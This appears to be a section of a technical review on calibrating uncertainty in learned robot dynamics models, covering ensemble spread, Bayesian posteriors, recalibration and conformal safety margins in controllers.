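Coverage measurements for rollouts are scarce. *HopCast* (2025) describes models that predict from their own outputs as a setting that calibration research rarely addresses.

Singh studied the Robotic World Model, a recurrent network by Li, Krause and Hutter that predicts the joint and body motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Their follow-up, RWM-U, uses a five-member ensemble and reduces the reward according to how much the members disagree. Singh tested the released ensemble and rebuilt the model from the published descriptions. Before training, the rebuilt model's losses and gradients matched the released code exactly, so a coding error is unlikely to explain later differences.

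The public data consist of ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second, about 0.13% of the data used for the original model. Singh divided the episodes into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps each.

Singh's experiment supported the central claim about the original model, that it learns to cope with its own errors by training on its own rollouts. The usual method instead trains each one-step prediction from the true state. Singh trained both versions repeatedly, leaving out two episodes each time. After 368 steps, the usual method's error was 5.9 times that of rollout training, which had the lower error on all ten held-out episodes. The usual method was slightly better at single-step prediction on short stretches of data.

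The released ensemble's disagreement also ranked errors well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the total error over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. Part of this correlation could arise because later predictions are worse, so Singh compared disagreement with a count of the steps. Disagreement ranked errors better at every horizon from eight steps on. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, it also ranked errors better than the size of the model's predicted movement, which requires no ensemble.

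But the spread was far too small. One-sigma coverage is the share of errors smaller than the spread, and it should be 68% if errors are normally distributed and the spread is the right size. It was 16% for the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Raising it to 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps. These figures are averages over 45 state variables and all steps up to the horizon, so joint coverage would be lower.

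### Why the spread is too small

The five members share a trunk, the recurrent part of the network that summarises the robot's recent history. Each member adds only a small output head, so 89% of its parameters are shared with every other member. If the trunk discards evidence that the ground is slippery, no head can recover it, and all five may make the same wrong prediction.

Singh therefore trained separate networks and combined them. At 100 steps, this improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on one pair of held-out episodes and 1.8 across all ten. Some of the gain may come from the separate networks having 3.5 times as many parameters in total. Their spread was still too small even at one step, as expected if all members share some errors.

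The released evaluation also feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member after each step, which erases the differences between members before they can accumulate. Suppose five members predict speeds that differ from the average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mm per step. If they all restart from the average, the lowest and highest predictions are 4 mm apart at every step. If each member instead continues from its own last prediction, the gap grows to 40 cm by step 100.

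When Singh rolled out each member of the released ensemble separately, one-sigma coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, which would shrink a thirtyfold gap to about 2.3-fold. The CRPS also improved, so the gain did not come only from wider intervals.

The table compares the ensembles when each member is rolled out separately. The one-step column gives the typical error divided by the error that the spread implies, so a calibrated ensemble has a value of 1.

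| Ensemble | Trajectories | One-step error relative to spread | One-sigma coverage over 100 steps (target 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, five members, shared trunk | 20 | 13 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five members, shared trunk | 4 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Rebuilt, five separate networks | 4 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Rebuilt, five members, shared trunk | 20 | not measured | 42% |
| Rebuilt, three separate networks | 20 | not measured | 48% |

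The rows with four trajectories use only two episodes, so the 60% is weak evidence.

Each member of the ensemble also predicts its own standard deviation σ for the next state, as the networks of Chua and colleagues do. RWM-U computes σ but leaves it out of the penalty. Including it would not have helped fill the gap, because in the released ensemble σ was about 1,800 times smaller than the one-step error.

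The training loss explains why. The code draws a random prediction from the member's normal distribution and squares its distance from the true value y. If the distribution has mean μ, the average loss is

(μ − y)² + σ².

Whatever the value of μ, the loss is smallest when σ is zero, so training pushes σ down even if the robot's motion is very noisy. The RWM-U paper had interpreted the small σ as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh tested whether the loss was the cause, using artificial data with known noise. Under the released loss, σ ended up 22 times too small. Under the log score, which the code also offers but doesn't use, it came within 2% of the true level on average. The mistake seems to be uncommon. Of 13 public code repositories that Singh inspected, ten have this kind of variance output, and only one offers the faulty loss as an option.

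Training on the log score can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the noise. Brunzema and colleagues simulated a point that circles quickly through some regions and slowly through others. About 82% of the training samples came from the slow regions. When the networks trained on the log score, large errors in the fast regions inflated the noise estimate, whereas training on the CRPS gave an estimate close to the true noise.

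A larger ensemble may not help. In a one-dimensional test from *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation* (2020), the members of an ensemble made nearly the same predictions even where they had no data, and this didn't change as the ensemble grew from 5 to 20 networks. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement beyond ten members, and that the coverage of deep ensembles rarely matches that of Gaussian processes.

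### Rescaling the quadruped's spread

The spread must be multiplied by 6.6 at one step and by 42 at 368 steps, so no single constant can correct it at both horizons. Singh instead fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested the factors on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn.

On the released ensemble, one-sigma coverage was within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every horizon. Two-sigma coverage, the share of errors smaller than twice the rescaled spread, was only 84% at 100 steps. A normal distribution would give 95%, so errors fell outside the two-sigma interval about three times as often as they should. The errors have heavy tails, so a scaling factor that fits ordinary errors is too small for the rare large ones.

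Rebuilt models gave mixed results on episodes they had not seen. Across all ten episodes, one-sigma coverage over 100 steps averaged 67%. But when Singh tested each factor on individual stretches of data, only 72 of 180 tests counted as calibrated. Coverage was too high on some stretches and too low on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

Fitting a factor directly to the 95% level would be a form of conformal prediction, but at that level the method needs at least 19 whole episodes that are exchangeable with the ones it is later applied to, and Singh had only ten. If the released ensemble was trained on these ten episodes, its errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones.

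Nobody recorded which data trained the released ensemble, so its training data may have included the test episodes. For the rebuilt models, testing on training episodes lowered the ratio of error to spread by about 35% at 100 steps but made no clear difference at one step. The released ensemble's coverage on new episodes could therefore be below 4.6%.

The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh trained no policies, so the harm from an undersized penalty is unknown. The RWM-U paper doesn't claim that the spread is a calibrated interval, and users can adjust the weight of the penalty. Singh also did not test the procedure that the released code uses to generate simulated experience for training a policy, in which a single ensemble member predicts each simulated robot's path. The ranking result supports using disagreement to avoid the model's worst predictions, but not to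 set a safety margin.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

In *Perturb and Correct*, Quint (2026) tested how a change of policy affects ensemble uncertainty. The experiments used 11 systems in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a pendulum on a cart to a humanoid body. Quint trained networks on data from expert policies to predict single transitions, then tested them on transitions from other policies and finally on "far" data, in which the system acts at random.

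The study also introduces a faster way to build an ensemble, starting from one trained network. It randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that the network's output on familiar data stays almost the same. Repeating this with new random changes gives 50 networks whose outputs are similar on familiar data but can differ elsewhere. On three systems where Quint timed it, this method was 47 to 62 times faster than training 50 separate networks.

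Quint measured detection as the probability that a random far transition gets a larger predicted variance than a random familiar one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a study with 27 training runs, detection on Ant, a four-legged body, rose from 0.862 for a mild policy change to 0.998 for random actions. On Humanoid, it fell from 0.570 to 0.343, so the networks became less uncertain, relative to familiar data, as the policy moved further away.

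The main comparison used ten runs and a different procedure for choosing settings. In the table, "ranking" is the Spearman correlation between predicted variance and squared error within the far data.

| System | Detection, five-network deep ensemble | Detection, perturbed ensemble | Ranking, five-network deep ensemble | Ranking, perturbed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
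| HalfCheetah | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Hopper | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Detection on Humanoid was far better here than in the 27-run study (0.84 against 0.343 for the same method). Quint cautions against comparing the two results directly, but the difference suggests that detection can depend heavily on the set-up. An engineer with only familiar data can't tell which result to expect.

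An ensemble can also be good at detecting unfamiliar data but bad at ranking its prediction errors, or the reverse. On HalfCheetah, the deep ensemble almost always gave far data a larger variance, but within those data its variance was almost no help in identifying the worst predictions. On Humanoid, it ranked errors well but did not detect the shift. It may have missed the shift because a humanoid acting at random soon falls over and then moves in ways that are easier to predict. In that case, a small variance would be correct, and the mistake would be using variance to detect unfamiliar data.

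The deep ensemble had only five members against 50 for the perturbed one, which gave Quint's method an advantage in the comparison. The method can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. If the random changes affect a new input much as they affect familiar data, the refitted layer cancels their effect there too, and the 50 networks agree whether or not they are right. The study doesn't measure coverage or test rollouts, so even near-perfect detection doesn't provide a region that a verifier could use.

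### Bayesian networks over long rollouts

When each rollout of a Bayesian network uses a single draw of weights throughout, differences between draws accumulate, as they do when ensemble members run separately. Experiments on dynamics have not established that a better approximation of the posterior also improves coverage, though it might be expected to.

Brunzema and colleagues changed only the training loss of networks whose last layer alone is Bayesian. They tested the change on 18 simulated systems and on recordings of the Mini Wheelbot, a robot that balances on a single wheel. On the robot, the standard method, which trains on the log score of single-step predictions, had a median error of 0.371 after 100 steps. Training on the CRPS of the model's own 40-step rollouts reduced this to 0.021, and the predictions remained stable for up to 700 steps, but the one-step squared error doubled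 from 0.005 to 0.010. Singh found the same trade-off on the quadruped.

On several simulated systems, the method that was most accurate over long rollouts covered the truth less often than a method using an older loss that also trains on rollouts. Brunzema and colleagues could improve coverage by pulling the weights more strongly towards the prior, and they recommend choosing how strongly on held-out data. This improvement came from tuning rather than from following Bayes' rule more closely. With a loss other than the log score, the resulting distribution over weights no longer approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior at all.

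Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, improve the approximation of the posterior itself. Their method updates the posterior after each observation, which suits a robot that has to learn while it moves. Earlier methods of this type ignore correlations between hidden units. If two units have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the error of their sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, but a method that ignores the correlation computes 1.41. Wright and colleagues keep these correlations and find that their method is generally more accurate than others of its kind. The posterior still depends on the prior and on treating each layer's output as normally distributed, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee correct coverage.

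### Sampling the full posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior, but it requires a lot of computation. It draws samples of all the weights by simulating a particle that moves through the space of possible weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. *Uncertainty and Structure in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) ran HMC on a damped pendulum. Sampling was too slow with the network from the main experiments, so the paper used a much smaller one and cut the data from 25 samples to 4.

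On small problems, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and related samplers tend to give wider uncertainty than methods that need less compute. In the one-dimensional test where ensemble members ended up making nearly the same predictions, networks sampled with a faster variant of HMC made clearly different predictions in the region without data.

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) shows how the choice of posterior affects a safety certificate, which is a lower bound on the probability that the modelled system reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior and takes less compute than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), gave a bound that was on average 1.88 times as high as with HMC. The paper attributes this to the lower uncertainty of the variational posterior.

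This doesn't prove that the HMC bound is right, because both certificates apply to the learned model, not the real system. For example, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports high-probability certificates for a simulated two-wheeled car, but notes that the network's uncertainty had no interpretable pattern and might not be well calibrated.

### Full posteriors under covariate shift

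The most thorough tests of HMC under distribution shift use image classifiers and measure accuracy. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that full posteriors can improve on ordinary training in both accuracy and calibration, but are fragile under covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigated why. One HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained network on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network. Deep ensembles of ten networks also beat HMC on most kinds of image corruption. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found the same weakness in a faster sampler whose predictions resemble those of HMC.

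The cause is easiest to see with an input that never varies in training. Suppose the warehouse robot has a load sensor that always reads zero in the training data. The sensor's weights are multiplied by zero, so the data provide no information about them, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each draw from the posterior therefore has different random weights for the sensor, and the predictions scatter once the robot carries a load. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the load has no effect on the network's predictions.

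Izmailov and colleagues show that the same thing happens with any linear dependency between inputs. If two wheel sensors always give the same reading in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, so predictions scatter when one sensor fails.

Coverage doesn't necessarily get worse when predictions become less accurate under shift. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared large ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian networks, again on tasks other than modelling dynamics. The ordinary ensembles did better on familiar data, and the Bayesian ones on measures for unfamiliar data.

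For the loaded robot, scatter may even be appropriate. If the load changes how the robot moves, an ensemble whose members all ignore the sensor will agree on a wrong path, while the wide set from the full posterior may contain the true one. Izmailov and colleagues restore accuracy with a prior that keeps weights the training data don't determine close to zero, which would also remove most of the scatter. If the load makes no difference, their prior is the better choice, because the scatter only makes the set too wide. Engineers can't tell from the training data which case holds, so the set's width, and therefore its coverage, depends on the prior they chose.

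## Experiments on recalibrating a trained dynamics model

Recalibration can help when a network ranks its errors well but gets their size wrong. It costs little and leaves the network itself unchanged.

### Mapping stated levels to observed frequencies

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, set out the standard algorithm for continuous outcomes:

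1. Hold out T cases from training.
2. For each case, record the level at which the outcome fell, meaning the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it.
3. For each level p, compute the share of cases with a recorded level of at most p.
4. Fit a non-decreasing function R from stated levels to observed shares. The usual choice is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases.
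5. For a new forecast, replace each stated cumulative probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the network's 95% quantile, R maps 0.95 to 0.80, so the network's 95% quantile becomes the 80% quantile in new forecasts. On eight standard datasets, none of them about dynamics, this recalibration reduced the average calibration error of a Bayesian neural network from 0.12 to 0.03.

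With enough independent data from one fixed distribution, the recalibrated probabilities match observed frequencies on average, but the guarantee is weaker for a finite sample. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) studies isotonic recalibration of mean predictions and notes that the result is calibrated on the fitting sample but not guaranteed to be calibrated for the next case. For full distributions, the fitted map also reaches 1 at the highest level in the calibration data, so it gives zero probability to any outcome above that level. With 99 exchangeable cases, the next outcome falls above it 1% of the time. Split conformal prediction makes a small correction that fixes this for a single coverage level.

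Variance scaling is simpler. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, multiply every predicted standard deviation by one factor s, which they fit by minimising the log score on held-out data. (Their printed formula has a sign error, and minimising it literally would shrink s to zero.) For normal forecasts the solution is

s² = average of ((y − μ)/σ)².

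*From Pixels to Newtons* (2026), which predicts forces in human joints from video, uses this formula with one factor per axis and computes each patient's factors from the other patients' data. A single factor can be estimated from little data, but it can't change the shape of the predicted distribution. It scales the stated variance to match the average squared error, so coverage is correct only if the errors are close to normal.

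Levi and colleagues also show that a forecast can be calibrated on average even if its width is random noise. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a heavy-tailed bell curve) whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard normal draw. This forecast is perfectly calibrated on average at every level, but when the width happens to be 0.1, its 90% interval covers only 47% of outcomes.

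They therefore propose a stricter definition, in which the mean squared error must equal σ² among all cases with the same predicted σ. Forecasts can meet this definition and still be poorly calibrated in some conditions. Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm everywhere, while the true value is 0.5 cm on dry concrete and 3 cm on the 10% of steps that cross wet tile. The fitted scaling factor is 1.06, so the network appears almost perfectly calibrated. After scaling, the forecasts meet the stricter definition and the 95% interval covers 95% of all steps, but it covers only 51% of those on wet tile.

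### Recalibration inside a planner

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) recalibrates the model repeatedly as the agent learns. After each round of experience, the agent splits all its data into a training set and a calibration set, refits the model on the first, fits the recalibration map on the second, and plans with the corrected model.

The inventory task used sales records for 100 supermarket items. A Bayesian network predicted demand, and a planner with a five-day horizon set the order quantities. The score counted wasted units and unmet demand equally.

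| | Recalibrated | Not recalibrated | Rule of thumb (1.5 × expected demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

These totals amount to an 18% improvement, although the figure in the paper's text is 14%. In an earlier simulation with one item in four stores, Kuleshov and colleagues found that the recalibrated model earned 1.3% more than a deep ensemble.

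Malik and colleagues also recalibrated the ensemble planner of Chua and colleagues on three simulated control tasks, using a separate recalibration map for each state variable. The recalibrated planner did at least as well as the original on all three. On HalfCheetah, a running two-legged body, it came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. A third set of tests involved choosing actions from context, without any dynamics. Recalibration clearly helped on most of the real datasets and made no difference on synthetic data that fitted the model's assumptions.

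These gains are in reward. The paper illustrates calibration only for one-step predictions, so it doesn't establish that the planner's rollouts were calibrated. They may not need to be, since Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

They also prove that, for systems with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy. The theorem requires calibration over the states that this same policy visits in the long run. A model that always predicted the long-run distribution, whatever the robot's state and command, would meet this condition but couldn't help choose a command. In the learning loop, however, the calibration data come from all earlier policies. After 20 rounds of equal size, the latest policy has supplied 5% of the data, and the policy the planner is about to choose has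 supplied none.

### From one step to twenty

In a simple example, the errors from each step add up. The one-step error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, and the network predicts exactly this distribution, so its one-step forecasts are calibrated on average. Part of the error may be a bias that is constant within a run but varies between runs, for example because the load sits differently each time. The rest is independent noise at each step. The correlation between the errors at two different steps equals the fraction of the error variance that comes from the bias.

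If the planner treats the errors as independent, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 × √20, or 0.45 cm, after 20 steps. The table gives the actual coverage of its 68% interval.

| Correlation between steps | Actual 20-step standard deviation | Coverage of the 68% interval | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.45 cm | 68% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 cm | 53% | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 cm | 32% | 2.4 |
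| 1 (one persistent bias) | 2.0 cm | 18% | 4.5 |

Across runs, one-step errors have the same distribution in every row, so recalibrating the one-step forecasts produces the same map each time and leaves the forecasts unchanged. Even an easily overlooked correlation of 0.05 lowers coverage by 15 percentage points.

The ensemble planner that Malik and colleagues recalibrated nearly satisfies the assumption in the first row. At every step, it draws the next state from one normal distribution fitted to the members' sampled predictions, which erases any lasting difference between members. *HopCast* tested a similar scheme on five simulated systems at three noise levels. The scheme's coverage was typically off by about 27 percentage points, averaged over nine target levels from 10% to 90%. Keeping the sampled paths separate reduced the gap to about 9 points.

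### Correcting the whole rollout

The most direct fix is to use a separate factor for each horizon. With a persistent bias, the right factor at step t is √t, which engineers can estimate from held-out rollouts without knowing why the errors grow. Per-horizon factors gave mixed results on unseen quadruped episodes. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) also recalibrates each horizon separately, but for yes-or-no predictions about patients. It fits a two-parameter curve to the classifier's output at each rollout horizon, then freezes the curves before testing.

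A separate factor for each horizon corrects the width at each step but not the dependence between steps. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) address both in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*. Their model predicts a whole path and the correlations between its time steps. They then fit one factor per step by minimising the log score of entire held-out trajectories, leaving the correlations unchanged. In four pedestrian-forecasting settings, this calibration improved the log score by 3.9, 0.1, 1.4 and 10.9, less than the variation between test cases. Modelling the correlations helped more, as even without calibration the full model beat a version that ignored them by 14 to 22. These scores measure likelihood, so a verifier can't use them to determine how often the path stays inside its tube.

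Engineers can also recalibrate a single number per trajectory, such as the robot's smallest clearance from the shelves. They would fit the recalibration map to the rank of the real clearance among the clearances in the sampled rollouts. This accounts for dependence between steps automatically, but each run provides only one data point. He and Yang's joint score applies the same principle with a conformal quantile.

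*HopCast* makes the correction depend on context, meaning the starting state, the current prediction and the number of steps so far. A second network looks up past rollout errors from similar contexts. These errors correct the prediction and supply its interval, which can narrow again later in a rollout. The typical coverage gap was about 7 points, against 9 for the best ensemble scheme, but on one of the five systems *HopCast* was worse at every noise level. The paper measured coverage at individual steps, not joint coverage. When *HopCast* replaced the ensemble in Chua and colleagues' planner, it earned about the same reward on four control tasks (7,170 against 7,100 on HalfCheetah), so better calibration over a rollout doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

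### Training on the model's own rollouts

A third remedy reduces the error itself. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes three options. A one-step model's errors compound. Using a separate predictor for each horizon avoids compounding, but there is more to learn as the horizon grows. Training a one-step model on its multi-step error is a compromise that adds no parameters.

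In the example, a fixed bias of 0.1 cm is hard to see in one step if the noise is also 0.1 cm. After 20 steps the bias has grown to 2 cm and the noise only to 0.45 cm, so a loss on the 20-step error penalises the bias heavily and can help the network correct it. If the bias changes from run to run, the network can correct it only if it can infer the bias from the recent history.

Long training rollouts take a lot of computation, and early in training they can amplify the model's mistakes. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) stops each training rollout once ensemble uncertainty passes a threshold set during a warm-up phase. On the quadruped ANYmal D, this matched the baselines' final performance with about 72% less rollout computation. The method uses uncertainty only to identify unreliable predictions, so the scale of the uncertainty matters less. Training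 on rollouts doesn't correct that scale. For example, the quadruped ensemble whose spread was far too small came from a method that trains on rollouts.

### What shift does to each remedy

A scaling factor fitted for each horizon reflects the errors in the setting where it was fitted. If a new load doubles the persistent bias, a correctly scaled 68% interval falls to 38% coverage, and nothing in the forecast indicates the drop to the planner. A map fitted to whole trajectories has the same problem. *HopCast* can look up different errors for a different context, but only if its memory contains similar cases. Rollout training prepares the network to handle errors along the recorded action sequences, but a new policy may produce different sequences. Singh found an advantage for rollout training on held-out episodes, but these differed from the training data only in the commanded velocity, which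 is a mild test.

Online recalibration updates the recalibration map as outcomes arrive. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, divide the stated probabilities into bands and run a separate correcting algorithm in each. In the long run, the corrected probabilities match observed frequencies to within a chosen tolerance on any bounded sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks. Their average CRPS is also worse than the original model's by at most a similar tolerance. Adaptive conformal inference has a comparable long-run calibration guarantee, but only for one coverage level at a time, and it has no such guarantee for CRPS.

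The method had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets in the main comparison. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The method also sped up a search for the best settings of a function, where each choice shifts the data. Deshpande and colleagues did not test rollouts, where late feedback and clustered misses would cause the same problems as they do for adaptive conformal inference.

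### Whether recalibration satisfies the theory

In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) assume that the true dynamics differ from the model's prediction by at most β times the model's uncertainty, at every state and action at once. They say neural networks "can be re-calibrated to satisfy" this assumption, citing Kuleshov and colleagues.

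But the cited algorithm guarantees calibration only on average, and the wet-tile example passes every test of average calibration even though its coverage is 51% in the cases that matter. Kuleshov and colleagues themselves warn that a shift in the data can make recalibrated estimates worse.

The difference is especially important because the theory relies only on one-step bounds. Curi and colleagues count it as a practical advantage that their method needs calibration for one step and not for the whole horizon, which is correct under their assumption. If the error is at most 0.2 cm at every state, the 20-step error in the additive example is at most 4 cm, however the errors depend on each other. An interval of ±0.2 cm that holds for 95% of steps on average gives no such limit, because the misses may be large and may all occur in the same run.

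Recalibration compares forecasts with observed outcomes, which include the system's randomness, whereas the assumption concerns only the model's error about the average next state. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and in some region the model is wrong by 0.3 cm while stating an epistemic uncertainty of 0.03 cm. Its 95% interval for the next state still covers 94% of outcomes there, so recalibration would barely change the interval. But the assumption would hold there only with a β of at least 10, because the error is ten times the stated epistemic uncertainty.

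## Experiments with conformal sets inside a controller

A conformal region, like a recalibrated forecast, can lose its coverage when the policy changes. A controller that uses the region to choose actions can cause that change. Engineers can avoid the problem by freezing the policy before they calibrate. Otherwise, they have to determine how much coverage changes when the region alters the policy. Five recent simulation studies cover both approaches.

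### Checking a finished policy against the unsafe states

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a policy together with a neural dynamics model. They run the trained policy from random starting states and calibrate a radius for each step of the network's rollout, aiming for 90% joint coverage. They calibrate the radii in two ways, by splitting the failure budget across the steps and by using the weighted maximum score of Cleaveland and colleagues. To check the policy from a new starting state, they roll out the network once, draw a region of the calibrated radius around each predicted state, and see whether any region touches an unsafe state.

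The method never passes a whole set of states through the network, so it avoids the growth that makes propagated sets large. The radius at step 20 comes from the errors of 20-step rollouts. When the safety limits form a box, such as a maximum angle for a pole balanced on a cart, the check only compares one coordinate at a time. For more complicated limits, engineers can use existing verification software for neural networks.

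The last step gives a yes or no for each starting state. To get a probability of safety, Ma and colleagues test N new starting states and compute

(share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, so the result can't exceed 83% even if every starting state passes. Lowering α to 1% would raise this limit to 91%, but splitting that 1% over 50 steps requires at least 4,999 calibration runs, compared with 499 when α is 10%.

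The theorem behind the formula assumes conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. The misses may therefore be concentrated among the starting states that pass the check. A safe correction is to subtract α from the share that pass instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α. This makes little difference when most starting states pass. If 95% pass, the result before the other corrections falls from 85.5% to 85%, and if only half pass, it falls from 45% to 40%.

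Ma and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 runs in each of seven settings, from the cart and pole to a simulated car with 72 observed quantities. On the cart and pole, their policy kept a high safety bound for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning had a useful bound beyond 20 steps. The runs all started with the pole close to upright and almost at rest, so the bound doesn't apply to a pole that is already falling.

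The paper doesn't report the achieved coverage or the width of the regions. The new starting states come from the same distribution as the calibration ones, and the policy is the same. Coverage should therefore be near or above the target, and the experiment doesn't test the regions under distribution shift.

On HalfCheetah, two of the existing methods earned more reward than Ma and colleagues' method but had weaker safety bounds. On the quadcopter tasks, two existing methods had safety bounds over long horizons because their drones had learned to stay almost where they started, which earned hardly any reward. Ma and colleagues avoid this by training for reward, small regions and verified safety together, and by lengthening the horizon as training proceeds.

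### Updating the bound during a flight

Calibrating once isn't possible if the network keeps learning while the robot moves. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) studies a quadcopter whose network adjusts all its layers in flight to predict wind force. The controller plans half a second ahead and needs a limit on the model's error, d, over that time.

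The error d can't be measured directly because the sensors record the state, not its rate of change. Cherenson and Panagou therefore compare how much the state changed over a time window with how much of that change the model accounts for. If the velocity rose by 0.5 metres per second and the model accounts for 0.3, then d added up to 0.2 over the window. The nonconformity score is the largest such discrepancy over any window within the last half second.

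The method then updates a threshold q for the score using a rule like that of adaptive conformal inference. With a 90% target and step size η, a miss raises q by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η. Each score arrives ten steps (half a second) late, so the method keeps ten thresholds and updates them in turn, much like the interleaved sequences that El Halabi and Brandt describe. Each threshold changes twice a second.

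The controller needs a limit on the peak error, but q limits only the error's accumulated effect. Deriving a peak limit from q requires a limit L on how fast the error d can change. An error that peaks at d* takes time to fall back to zero, so it must add up to at least d*²/(2L). The peak is therefore at most √(2Lq), with a different formula when q is large. If L is 2 m/s³ and q is 0.04 m/s, the limit is 0.4 m/s². Underestimating L by a factor of four would halve the calculated limit.

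In the test, the quadcopter had five seconds to fly nine metres through a narrow gap between obstacles. When the network adapted, the bound covered the true error 98.77% of the time against a target of 90%, and the tube around the planned path was thin enough to fit through the gap. When the network was frozen, coverage was still 94.0%, but the errors were larger and the tube was too wide to fit. A bound from a disturbance observer, a standard tool in control engineering, covered the error only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle.

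The theorem can't explain the high coverage, because it guarantees coverage only in the long run. Each threshold gets only about nine updates in five seconds, after which the formula allows the miss rate to differ from 10% by at least 11 percentage points, whatever the step size. The conservative conversion from accumulated error to peak error probably accounts for much of the excess coverage. The simulated wind force also includes random noise, which doesn't fit the assumption that d changes at a limited rate.

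The safety guarantee also assumes that the controller can always find a safe command, however large the bound becomes. A run of misses could raise the bound just as the quadcopter enters the gap.

### When a safety margin causes the accident

In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show that adding a calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. They study controllers based on barrier functions, which measure how far the system is from danger. At each moment, the controller takes the commands that keep the barrier function from falling too fast and picks the one closest to its preferred command. It allows for a model error of size r in the worst direction, where r comes from conformal calibration.

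In their example, x could be a robot's distance from a shelf. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, the motor command, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, as if the motor were wired backwards. During calibration the command is always −0.3. The robot moves away from the shelf in every run, and in 90% of two-second runs the model error stays below 1.34. Engineers then add a barrier controller with r = 1.34, which requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that this will back the robot away from the shelf, but it drives the robot into the shelf in every run. The error always exceeds 1.34, so coverage drops from 90% to zero.

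The calibration runs contained no positive commands, so they did not reveal the problem. A real motor is unlikely to be modelled this badly, but the same problem occurred in a milder form in a simulated maze. A point-like robot had to pass 17 obstacles, and disturbances were strongest near them. Each of 20 episodes had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs under the current policy, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the results of the last episode.

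| How the margin was set | Margin r | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once, while a margin of about 2.75 was in use | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every episode | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with an allowance for the next policy change | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Ignoring the shift lowered coverage by about 32 percentage points, to 66.8%, a larger drop than the shortfall from the target. To be 95% sure of reaching the target, the method sets the margin at the 198th smallest of 200 errors, which would give about 98.5% coverage on average without any shift.

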